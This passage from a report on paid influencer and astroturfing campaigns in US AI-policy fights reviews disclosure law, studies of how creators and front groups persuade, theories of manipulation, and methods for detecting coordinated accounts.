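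Creators with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most likely to be interested. NewsGuard divided the sample into three groups by audience size, so each comparison is based on a small number of people.

Heather Overstreet, a conservative in Missouri with 73,200 TikTok followers, was one of the creators who questioned the offer. She asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that". She was right about TikTok's policy. She also cited Missouri's disclosure requirements, but such state rules generally don't govern a race for Congress. Under the FEC's exemption, a real campaign making the same offer would not have had to put a disclaimer on the video. The creators who accepted were agreeing to mislead their followers and break TikTok's rules, but probably not federal election law.

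The sting offers no direct evidence about issue advocacy, because creators were asked to support a candidate. They might be more willing to hide a fee for praising American AI, since that seems less like interfering in an election, or less willing if they disliked the industry.

### The free-speech case against compelled disclosure

A law that covered the $5,000 video would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The US Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech and private membership in political groups, and some of the people it protected had very good reasons to stay anonymous.

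In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. Members had lost jobs and faced threats and violence after their names became public. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the organisation could keep its list private, because exposure would deter people from joining.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned a single citizen, Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court struck down the law as it applied to her, reasoning that an author may fear retaliation or want readers to judge the argument without knowing who wrote it.

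In the most recent of these cases, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court voted 6 to 3 to strike down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their largest donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the filings online. The court held that a state must tailor a disclosure rule closely to an important purpose, and that California was collecting far more names than it used.

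People on both sides of the AI dispute could make similar arguments. An engineer at an AI company who donates to a group that wants to ban superintelligence might reasonably worry about losing their job. An investor who supports Build American AI might worry about threats from people who think AI will kill everyone. Neither group of donors obviously faces the danger that NAACP members faced in Alabama, but a general rule would also apply to future causes whose supporters do face it.

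A label also affects the message. Adam Silver, who chairs California's Fair Political Practices Commission and supports disclosure, said in an interview about labels for AI-generated campaign ads that a disclaimer becomes "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker" (Greenwood 2026, *Q&A*). A government that orders creators to add words to a political video is regulating political speech, even if the words are true.

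The main reply comes from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the decision that let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections. In the same case, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules, reasoning that transparency lets voters "make informed decisions and give proper weight to different speakers and messages". They rejected the argument that Congress may require disclosure only for advertisements that amount to a request for votes.

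McIntyre's case also differs from the creator's because she was giving her own opinion at her own expense, and anonymity hid her from hostile neighbours. The creator already appears on camera under a familiar name. Without a label, viewers don't know that someone else supplied the money and the script. Requiring disclosure of the payment would not expose an author who wants to stay anonymous, though it could expose a small organisation that wants anonymity.

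Still, *Citizens United* was about advertisements that named a candidate shortly before an election, and the court relied heavily on voters' need to make an informed choice. A video about American AI in a year without an election has less in common with those advertisements. The closest precedent is *United States v. Harriss* (1954), in which the court upheld a lobbying disclosure law after interpreting it narrowly. It accepted that Congress could require disclosure of direct pressure on its members, including pressure through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". That reasoning would better support a rule for paid posts that urge followers to write to Congress than one for paid posts that only praise or criticise an industry.

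A carefully written rule could avoid many of the constitutional objections. It might apply only when an organisation pays a creator more than a set amount for a message meant to influence legislation, and require a label naming the organisation. Donors would keep their privacy, but most viewers would learn little about who provided the money from a name like Build American AI.

Requiring the label to list the largest donors would be more informative but harder to defend in court, though it might survive. In September 2021, two months after the *Bonta* decision, a federal appeals court upheld a Rhode Island law that makes some groups list their top five donors on their advertisements. That law applies to messages that urge a vote, or that name a candidate or referendum shortly before the vote, so a nonprofit could still pay a creator in Rhode Island $5,000 to praise American AI without listing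 anyone.

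## What these campaigns do to opinion and trust

Disclosure laws assume that people judge a message differently once they know who paid for it. They would also matter much less if paid creators and invented citizens' groups rarely changed anyone's mind. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas, but seldom with a single paid video about a policy, which is what sponsors often buy.

### Following creators for five months

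The strongest evidence that creators persuade comes from the 2024 US election. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged most participants to follow five new creators who matched their interests. A third of this group got progressive creators who mostly cover politics, and another third got creators who mostly post about subjects like food or fashion but occasionally make a video with a liberal message about policy. The rest of the group got creators who avoid politics. The remaining participants received either progressive messages by text and email or nothing.

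People don't necessarily watch what a researcher recommends, so some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz about their creators' videos. The quizzes covered only non-political content. The main results come from these participants, who watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator. The experiment was large, but each of these quiz groups began with only about 360 people.

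Just before the election, people who followed progressive creators of either type held views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed non-political creators. In a line of 100 people ordered from most conservative to most liberal, a shift of that size would move the person in the middle about four places.

The effect also appeared when participants decided how to give away real money. In January the researchers asked them to divide $100 among charities and promised to carry out 50 randomly selected choices. In the group that had received nothing, 61% gave to a liberal organisation. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people who had followed the mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who had followed the political ones. The texts and emails raised it by about 5 points. But none of the creators made people more likely to register,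 vote or protest.

Some of the difference in views arose because people who followed non-political creators became more conservative. The researchers think the quizzes led these participants to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was prominent. On a five-point scale of agreement with progressive ideas about the economy and politics, followers of political creators scored 0.14 points higher before the election than followers of non-political creators, but only 0.06 points higher than people who had received nothing. The larger figure is more relevant if a sponsor's videos replace others that people would have watched, and the smaller one if the videos add to their screen time.

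The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect as the political ones, although only 20% of their videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Participants also rated them more trustworthy. This gives some support to Build American AI's decision to hire lifestyle creators. But the two sets of creators differed in other ways, and the researchers did not vary how often the same person talked about politics. Changing the subject also carries a risk, since a study that Chmel and colleagues cite found that loyal followers of some Instagram influencers became less engaged after those influencers suddenly began posting about the Israel–Hamas war.

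All the mostly apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make around ten videos over a year. Two of the study's authors come from that programme, including Nate Lubin, who described sending creators monthly briefs. These two helped design the experiment and interpret the results but could not see the data, and the team had published its analysis plan beforehand. The team used a more lenient statistical test wherever it had predicted the direction of an effect. Nearly three-quarters of participants guessed that the study concerned creators' influence on political attitudes, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because people who followed mostly apolitical creators moved left even though they did not see the content as political.

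These effects are larger than those of most campaign advertising. An earlier review of field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no detectable effect on average on how Americans voted. But Chmel and colleagues measured the effects of months of attention to five creators, which they rewarded with cash. A month-long field experiment with college students, which they cite, found no change in attitudes. The results from Chmel and colleagues are good evidence about the effects of fellowships and retainers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a single sponsored post. However, people may be easier to persuade when they have chosen a creator themselves and followed them for years.

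### Front groups and fake comments

The evidence on front groups is older and comes from a smaller study. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007), 204 American students read material from one of three real groups whose names suggested the opposite of what the groups wanted. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed federal limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed controls on drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed anti-litter regulation.

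Each student read a press release of about 440 words on an issue where they had earlier favoured government action. Their average support for that action fell from 5.57 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale, and their opinion of the group improved.

The press release may not have caused the whole fall. The researchers had picked issues on which each student had scored high, and people who score high once tend to score a little lower the next time, whatever they read. Every student read a press release, so the study had no control group to measure this effect. It also had no group that read the same arguments under a company's name. The study therefore suggests that a front group's arguments can persuade people, but it can't show that hiding the company made the arguments more persuasive. The researchers also acknowledge that students' political views are unusually changeable and that people pay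 more attention to a message in an experiment than they would at home.

The study's best evidence is about warnings, because the researchers assigned them at random. A week before the press release, 116 students read a general warning about groups that mislead the public, and 88 read an unrelated article. Support for government action then fell by 0.17 points among students who had read the warning and by 0.38 points among those who had not.

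Fake comments work differently from a press release because they appear to come from several separate people. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) studied how pro-Russian comments affected the opinions of 2,353 people and how certain they were of those opinions. Zerback and Töpfl, in *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, found that only a few such comments could bias readers' sense of what the public thinks.

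A campaign can mislead people about public opinion without changing their own views. That may be enough for a sponsor, since many of these campaigns target officials. The hired speakers in New Orleans did not need to persuade any residents if they could make council members think residents supported the gas plant.

Zerback and Töpfl tried three kinds of warning on readers of the fake comments, but only one worked, and only for a short time. It rebutted the arguments that readers later saw in the comments, so anyone using it against a real campaign would need to know the campaign's arguments before it began. The general warning that Pfau and colleagues used would be much easier to spread, but they tested its effect on students' own opinions, not on what students thought other people believed.

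### How a label might work

A label on a paid post can change how people judge it only if they notice the label, realise that someone is paying to persuade them, and then give the message less weight.

Each step can fail. Viewers may miss a disclosure in a hidden comment, or think "ad" means the sponsor is selling a product. Followers who understand the sponsorship may still trust the creator because they think someone they like wouldn't take money to say something false. Some creators turn down sponsors they disagree with, so these followers will sometimes be right.

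The experiment by Chmel and colleagues did not compare labeled videos with unlabeled ones, so it does not show what effect labels have. Surveys at least show how people expect to react. Rainey Center's *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,017 registered voters. In that poll, 47% said they would trust a creator less if a political post was disclosed as paid for by a campaign, 11% said they would trust the creator more, and 29% said it would make no difference.

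The question included no point of comparison for the creator. Someone could reasonably trust a creator who discloses a payment less than an unpaid creator but more than one who hides a payment. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions, and the question was about trust in the creator, not belief in the message.

The 47% is a much better argument for requiring a label than for letting sponsors leave it off, because it means the payment matters to the audience. Unless everyone has to disclose, a creator who does so risks losing followers' trust while a competitor who hides the fee keeps it. Kevin Ortega-Rojas labeled his post for Kalshi and faced so many complaints that he took it down.

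In the same poll, 48% said that campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates, even if the payments are disclosed. 18% said they should be allowed to, 17% said only for some types of content, and 17% weren't sure. The question was about candidates, and people might be more tolerant of payments to discuss AI policy, or of a health department paying for posts about vaccines. The published results do not list the poll's funder.

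Marketing firms have asked questions more favorable to creators. In 2024, EMARKETER's *Political campaigns tap into creator power for 2024 elections* cited a survey for Billion Dollar Boy, an influencer marketing agency, in which 52% of American consumers welcomed political posts by creators, including 21% who welcomed them only if the creator wasn't paid and 31% who didn't set that condition. Sprout Social, which sells social media software, found that 87% of social media users thought creators should speak out on social issues that match their values. That statement is hard to disagree with, and it doesn't address creators whose opinions came from a sponsor. Both firms have an interest in showing that audiences like hearing from creators.

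It is also unclear how much more effect a label would have if it named the sponsor, but one poll gives some reason to think the name matters. In April 2026, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked roughly 1,000 registered voters which groups they most feared had too much influence on US politics (*Navigator Update 05.12.2026*, 2026). Billionaire CEOs came first, at 52%, followed by wealthy donors at 41%. Social media influencers were near the bottom, at about 12%, and advocacy groups and nonprofits were last, at about 9%.

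If those figures are right, voters worry much more about the people who fund campaigns than about the people who appear in them. A label with only the word "ad" would not identify the funders. A label naming Build American AI would identify an advocacy group, the kind of organisation voters worry about least, but not the billionaires behind its parent super PAC.

### What exposure repairs

Pfau and colleagues also tested a much stronger disclosure than a label. A week after reading the press release, the students read a news story of about 445 words that exposed the front group and named one of its corporate sponsors (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola, depending on the issue). The table gives their average scores on seven-point scales.

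| What students rated | At the start | After the press release | After the exposé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Government action, students with a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Government action, students without a warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

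The researchers concluded that exposure completely cancelled the campaign's influence, but the students without a warning recovered only 0.14 of the 0.38 points they had lost, or a little over a third. The average for all students nearly returned to where it began because the students with a warning ended up above their starting point. The groups were small and the researchers did not test the difference between warned and unwarned students, so chance may explain some of it. Still, most people who see a front group's material have had no warning, so they are more like the students who recovered less.

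The exposé damaged the front group far more than its message. The group's credibility fell by almost a full point, while support for government action rose by about a fifth of a point. The companies also lost credibility, so sponsors have a reason to worry about being caught. But a campaign could still be worthwhile for a sponsor that cares more about the policy than its reputation, or that doesn't expect to be found out.

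Every student in the experiment read the exposé within about a week. Nick Sortor exposed the soda posts almost as fast, but many people who saw those posts probably never saw his. It took eight years for a publication to identify Get Government Off Our Back as a tobacco front group.

Lock and Seele compared how people judge astroturfing and genuine grassroots lobbying by asking participants to rate organisations from short descriptions. Participants found the astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy or authentic, and associated it with manipulation. They trusted it even less when they thought astroturfing was common.

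### Suspicion of sincere speakers

Exposing a paid campaign can also harm creators who had no part in it. Once viewers know that sponsors have secretly bought some posts, they have reason to doubt similar unpaid posts too. Suppose 100 creators oppose a bill and sponsors have secretly paid ten of them. A viewer who can't tell which ten must either trust all 100 or discount 90 honest people. Political Wire's *Political Campaigns Are Quietly Paying Influencers* (2026) quotes The New York Times on the same problem in elections, where concealed fees make it "impossible to know what’s genuine support".

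Unpaid creators have no good way to defend themselves against an accusation that they took money, because unlike paid creators they have no contract to show. This makes the accusation convenient for anyone who would rather not answer an argument. People on both sides of the AI dispute have used it, in the arguments over chip exports and over Jacob Coxon's resignation. Many of the people accused had probably never been paid, but the accusations were plausible partly because some groups on each side had paid creators.

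The closest research on this problem is about organisations. Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, argue that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations, which people usually expect to speak authentically for their members. Lock and Seele's finding about frequency similarly suggests that each new scandal could make people harsher about the next group they suspect, but that finding concerns groups that really were astroturfing. Pfau and colleagues measured trust only in the exposed group and its sponsor, not in other groups with similar views.

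None of these studies measured how news of one creator's secret payment affects trust in unpaid creators. Researchers could easily test this by showing half of their participants a news report about paid posts, then showing everyone the same video by an unpaid creator and comparing how much the two groups trusted it.

Surveys suggest that many people are already suspicious of influencers who post about politics, and that they draw little distinction between the ways influencers are paid. In the Rainey Center poll, half of voters trusted political information from influencers less than information from national news organisations, and 15% trusted it more. When asked whether it was more concerning for a campaign or PAC to pay a creator, or for a creator to earn money from the platform while posting about politics, 53% said both concerned them equally. The two arrangements are very different,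 because platform income, which is how many creators make a living, doesn't give a sponsor control over what they say, although it may reward them for being provocative.

More suspicion can be justified if sponsors have bought a noticeable share of the posts about a bill, since viewers who trusted every post were too trusting. It does harm when viewers can't tell which creators to doubt. Better disclosure might help them tell, but only if creators comply, because viewers who rely on labels will be more likely to trust an unlabeled post that a sponsor secretly bought.

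### What Americans think about AI

The AI industry's campaigns face a sceptical public. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a June survey of 1,000 people, about 63% said that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, not ordinary Americans, and most doubted that they had any influence over how AI is governed. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that a poll for Politico had found broad scepticism about both AI and crypto.

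Opposition to data centres is especially clear. In an August poll of 1,200 registered voters by the Texas Politics Project (2026), 57% opposed building a data centre in their community and 30% supported it. It was the second survey in a row in which a majority of Texans opposed this.

People who gave these answers don't necessarily support what AI safety groups want. A person can think that AI mostly enriches investors and still oppose a ban on superintelligence, or have no opinion about it. Someone who objects to a data centre may worry about noise or electricity bills. None of these questions offered a choice between state laws and a single national standard.

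The answers also don't show how much people care. The Rainey Center asked voters which technology issue mattered most to their vote. Only 6% chose AI safety and regulation, 7% chose AI's effect on jobs, and 6% chose the energy and environmental impact of AI and data centres. These three add up to 19%, slightly below the 20% who chose misinformation. The list included only technology issues, so the poll doesn't show how AI would compare with health care or the cost of living.

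### Why popularity is not proof

Sponsors usually report what is easy to count, such as views of ControlAI's videos or names on Build American AI's list, but these counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

A view count shows only how often a video was played. A viewer may have stopped listening, disagreed or already held the same opinion, and platforms tend to show people videos similar to those they already watch. A million views from undecided voters can also have a very different value to a sponsor than a million from committed supporters. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, participants watched dozens of videos and took quizzes on them, yet their opinions shifted only slightly.

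People who sign up may have agreed with the group before they saw its ad, and few of ControlAI's subscribers go on to write to lawmakers.

Shifts in the polls are hard to attribute to these campaigns because much else happened at the same time. AI companies released more capable systems, towns fought over data centres, Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience, and industry and safety groups campaigned against each other. If concern about AI rose after a safety group's videos came out, it might have risen just as much without them. An industry campaign might have limited a rise in concern without stopping it. Small shifts could also easily be due to chance if they are less than about four percentage points between two polls of 1,000 people each.

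To measure a campaign's effect, a sponsor would need a similar group of people who hadn't seen it. The sponsor could choose at random which cities received the posts, then survey people in all of them before and after. Comparison areas alone aren't enough, as the flu-shot campaign showed, because the areas may differ from the start and the effect may be too small to detect. As a rough guide, reliably detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many. Good information about people's earlier views can reduce those numbers.

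A group that spends millions on advertising can afford a survey of that size, but neither Build American AI nor ControlAI is known to have published one.

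## How to tell legitimate advocacy from manipulation

Almost every advocacy group spends money, plans its messages and tries to change people's minds. If these activities counted as manipulation, most political speech would too. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and each of their main answers fits some paid campaigns better than others.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

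One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that you aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

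An undisclosed fee fits this account of manipulation well, though some fees are easier to discover than others. People who saw Southwest Gas's posts could click a link and work out who had paid, but viewers of the videos made for Fazze could not have found its client, who is still unknown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that the main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people often notice it while it is happening, as with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That version fits paid creators better, since followers usually know that a creator wants to persuade them but not that a company does. It still doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

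Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that a manipulator gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion can do that too, so trickery accounts add that the manipulator leads people into some error. The error may be a false belief, but Noggle's earlier work also counts an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters for the decision. A campaign that names its sponsor can therefore still manipulate people.

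The philosophers Claudia Mills and Jason Hanna disagree about whether manipulators must know that their reasons are bad. Mills thinks they must. For Hanna, it is enough that the reasons are bad. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, and frightens viewers by telling them so. If the danger turned out not to exist, Mills would probably call this an honest mistake, while Hanna might call it manipulation. The same goes for an investor who sincerely but wrongly warns that state AI laws would let China win.

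A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has not lied or hidden anything. This kind of pressure seems more likely to affect a creator who depends on a sponsor than a viewer who can scroll past.

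On all three accounts, a campaign can appeal to emotion without manipulating anyone. Graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even if viewers learn nothing new from them. An attempt at manipulation can also fail, as Fazze's fake accounts did when they reached hardly anyone.

### Real people in sponsored campaigns

The people who speak for a campaign that claims public support may be entirely sincere. The sociologist Edward Walker has studied the consultants who organise such support for paying clients. His book *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) opens with a student named Connor, who had drifted between traditional colleges before she enrolled at a for-profit one. A two-year degree there cost more than $44,000, but the college was in her home town and she could take night classes while keeping a day job. If a student like Connor opposed stricter rules for such colleges, she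 would be defending something she valued, even if the industry had paid her travel costs.

*Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (Walker, 2012) estimated that grass-roots consulting had become a $1 billion-a-year industry. Drawing on interviews, surveys and public records, Walker found that Fortune 500 companies hire these consultants to fight regulation and respond to protests, and that some advocacy groups now hire them too. The article refers to an old theory that bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. Walker argues that such alliances rarely form by themselves, so businesses "often need to manufacture their own Baptists".

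This evidence doesn't contradict the hidden-influence account, but it shows why exposing a group's organiser doesn't establish what its members think. Many members of the National Smokers Alliance probably meant what they wrote to OSHA, even though the officials who read their letters didn't know how much a cigarette company had paid to encourage members to write.

*The Industry Behind TurboTax's Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) argues that the most deceptive of these campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups expose them, a more optimistic view than some critics hold. But researchers can only study exposed campaigns, which are the most likely to have backfired.

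### Six questions about a campaign

These accounts suggest six questions to ask about a campaign. None is about whether the cause is good, because people would disagree about that and might then excuse their own side's methods.

One sign of legitimate advocacy is that the post itself names the sponsor. Viewers decide how much to trust a post while they are watching, so a financial report months later can't help them. The Associated Press reported that Shaka Smith, an influencer with more than 700,000 Instagram followers, opened a video supporting Tom Steyer with the words "This is an ad" and said in the caption that Steyer's campaign had paid for it.

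One test is whether the creator could refuse, change or contradict the script. An endorsement is useful evidence only if the creator was free to reach a different conclusion. Viewers learn more from five creators who support a bill after studying it, and who were free to oppose it, than from fifty who read the same lines.

Linzer and colleagues point out that payment and genuine belief often go together, and a creator's old posts may show whether they held the view before they were paid. But a fee still matters when the creator is sincere, because it can influence which of their opinions they share and how often. Nichols and Spencer argue that a paid post presented as personal opinion deceives voters even when the creator believes it.

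One test is whether the factual claims are accurate. Naming a sponsor doesn't correct a false statistic. Another is whether the campaign chose accurate facts to leave a false impression, as Fazze did with Le Monde's article.

One way to tell legitimate advocacy from manipulation is to check whether the supporters are real and know what they have joined. Real people signed the petition of Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, but some of them wanted the opposite of what the measure would have done.

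One sign of legitimate advocacy is that the campaign is honest about its size and origin. This matters because officials often treat the number of separate voices as evidence of what the public wants. A company can organise real supporters without misleading anyone if it says it organised them.

| Campaign | Sponsor named with the message? | Creator or speaker free to change it? | Held the view before? | Facts accurate? | Supporters real and informed? | Honest about size and origin? |
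|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged coal letters, 2009 | No | No, someone else wrote in the groups' names | Unknown | False signatures; rest unknown | No | No |
| Hired speakers in New Orleans | No | Unknown | One said he wasn't political; mostly unknown | Unknown | Real people, invented support | No |
| Fazze's vaccine offers | No | Free to refuse; detailed brief | Probably not | No | Real creators and fake accounts; client hidden | No |
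| National Smokers Alliance | No | Members could ignore requests | Probably, for many | Not on secondhand smoke | Real, but not told who funded it | No, it hid its origin |
| Build American AI's creator videos | Some said "ad" without naming it | Free to refuse; freedom to edit unknown | Unknown | No false claim established | Real; knowledge of funders unknown | Origin hidden from viewers |
| Colorado's vaccine posts | Yes | Own words, but the state had the final say | Unknown for most | Yes | Yes | Mostly; cost and names came out through records requests |
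| Plz Don't Kill Us fellowship | Unknown | Yes, almost completely | Varied | Not checked | Yes | No false claim known |
| ControlAI's SciShow episode | Yes, but not ControlAI's funders | Apparently, to some extent | Partly; the host doubts extinction | No clear error; left "extinction" out of a quotation | Yes | Yes |

A campaign can do well on some questions and badly on others, so the answers don't divide these campaigns into honest and manipulative ones. Colorado does well on almost every question but kept control of the posts. SciShow named its sponsor but had a host who didn't fully share the sponsor's fears.

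Adding up the answers wouldn't produce a fair ranking, because some failures are much worse than others. A forged signature discredits a letter even if everything else in it is accurate, while a creator who had no opinion about vaccines until Colorado hired them has done nothing wrong. Several of the unknown answers concern creators' freedom and earlier beliefs, which outsiders usually can't see. Readers may be tempted to assume the worst about these when they disagree with the campaign.

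### True messages from hidden sponsors

Suppose a health department secretly pays a sincere parent to recommend the flu shot. This could still be manipulation under the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, which includes leading people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Some viewers would get the shot because they thought an ordinary parent had recommended it without being asked.

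That doesn't settle whether the department acted wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a manipulative nudge, a subtle influence meant to lead people to a better choice, can sometimes be justified. Secrecy would be easiest to defend in an emergency where a label was likely to lead to deaths. But nearly all sponsors think their message is true and important, so an exception for true and important messages would cover nearly all of them.

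### Open sponsors and misleading messages

Seeing a sponsor's name gives viewers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them what has been left out. ControlAI's paid collaboration titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" would be just as misleading with the group's name in large letters. On Noggle's view, the problem is that the title may produce more fear than the evidence supports, not that it is frightening. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much fear the evidence supports. The promise of a 17-second trick is easier to judge because ControlAI's own estimate of its chances is far less hopeful.

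The political scientist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy should appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share. Leading the Future's committees praised one candidate for fighting MAGA and another for being a "MAGA warrior". Whatever the donors' real reasons, they could hardly accept both. Public First's network also changed its messages about Trump to suit the audience, so it fails Dowding's test too.

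Dowding's test is so demanding that most election campaigns would fail it at some point. It is still useful in policy fights because it distinguishes campaigners who simplify their own argument from those who use one they don't believe. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements about family life probably pass, even though they left out the institute's more drastic aims.

### Fellowships that choose their members

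A fellowship like Plz Don't Kill Us can influence what creators say without giving orders. A fellow who wants to stay friends with the hosts is a little like a patient who doesn't want to upset the doctor, though much less is at stake.

Choosing people who are likely to agree isn't manipulative in itself. Political parties choose speakers this way, and Andreessen Horowitz is free to do the same with its fellowship. The problem begins when an audience mistakes similar arguments from twenty former fellows for twenty independent judgements. Fellows could largely solve this by telling viewers about the fellowship, but it is less clear how long they should keep doing so. A year seems too short for a fellow who still gets work through the programme, but too long for one who attended for a month and never heard from the organisers again.

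### Anonymous speakers who fear reprisal

Some people have good reasons to hide who they are. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who took part in the Arab Spring protests online and concealed their identities from their governments, and classifies this as inauthentic but harmless.

An account may be called "inauthentic" because it hides a real person's identity or because it invents a person. A protester who posts under a false name is still a real person in the country who holds the opinion. The US military accounts that attacked China's vaccine posed as Filipinos who did not exist, so readers who trusted them were wrong to think the posts expressed the views of people in the Philippines.

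An anonymous speaker can therefore withhold their name and still be honest about everything else. An engineer who fears losing their job can say that they work for an AI company without giving their name, as long as they don't post from ten accounts. This reasoning is weaker for donors, whose names may matter more to the audience because a donor can buy hundreds of messages. American courts give some protection to both anonymous speakers and anonymous donors.

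### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can most easily detect accounts that act together. Franziska Keller and colleagues developed a method for this by studying how South Korea's secret service tried to influence the country's 2012 elections on Twitter. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) then tested the method on campaigns that Twitter had exposed in many countries.

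The method links two accounts if they post the same message within a minute of each other, or if they retweet the same message within a minute of each other on at least ten occasions. It flags any account with at least one link. The researchers expected this to work because hired workers have little reason to put in effort that their employers don't check. These workers copy messages, run several accounts at once and tend to post during office hours. People in a real movement respond to one another, so their posts vary more and spread over a longer time.

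Across the campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the method flagged an average of 74% of the accounts. In a Russian campaign aimed at Americans, it flagged more than 80%, compared with about 1% of ordinary US users who tweeted about as often. It also flagged few participants in #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which influencers and other users encouraged people to get vaccinated.

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most flagged accounts could belong to ordinary users, who vastly outnumber campaign accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts discussing a bill belong to a secret campaign. At these rates, the method would flag about 800 of them and almost 10,000 ordinary users, so about 93% of the flagged accounts would be false positives. The real false-positive rate could be higher, because each person in a larger group has more chances to match somebody by accident. Investigators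 should use the method to decide which accounts to examine further, and should not accuse anyone based on a flag alone.

Schoch and colleagues also tried counting ordinary retweets between accounts as links, whatever the timing, but this produced the most false positives. Supporters of a real movement retweet each other constantly. Even a network correctly identified as a campaign may include sincere people, because such operations mix organised and spontaneous behaviour, according to *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*.

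The method can also miss campaigns. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared when accounts shared the same links, and found little or no coordination over short periods in its 2019 sets of Chinese and Iranian accounts, though it did find some in later sets from both countries. Twitter may also have used similar techniques to find the campaigns in the first place, which would make the method look better than it is. The South Korean case partly avoids this problem, because the account names came from agents' laptops.

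The method would be especially likely to miss paid creators. Colorado's creators put approved information in their own words, so few would have published identical messages in the same minute. But the method might flag honest volunteers who paste a group's suggested post as soon as the group emails it.

Coordination doesn't imply deception. In June 2020, many teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa and then not attend. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they did not use fake accounts or try to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found no agreed definition of coordination, and no accepted statistical model of how alike unconnected users would look by chance. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*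 (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

Platforms that act on such evidence can hurt innocent people. Linzer and colleagues warn that closer scrutiny could lead platforms to remove harmless posts by creators who never worked together.

### What only contracts and payment records can show

Outsiders can learn more by combining several kinds of evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mayor Mamdani's Friendly Influencers and the Funding of Public Messaging* identified 189 influencers with ties to New York City's administration after the mayor's team did not supply a list. Its researchers used image searches to identify people at a press briefing, counted posts about the administration, and looked for press coverage and city contracts. Such a list can reveal relationships, but attending a briefing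 doesn't prove that anyone took money. *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025) combined fieldwork, computational methods and economic modelling to study the scale and cost of hiring influencers in the 2022 Philippine elections. Such estimates help measure the industry but don't prove what any one creator did.

Payment records are much better evidence, although they can be vague or wrong. Chuck Park, a congressional candidate in Queens, reported a $300 payment to Josh Greene as "staff salary". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Park later told The New York Times that Greene had never been on the staff. A Pennsylvania super PAC listed payments to nearly 50 influencers as "social media consulting".

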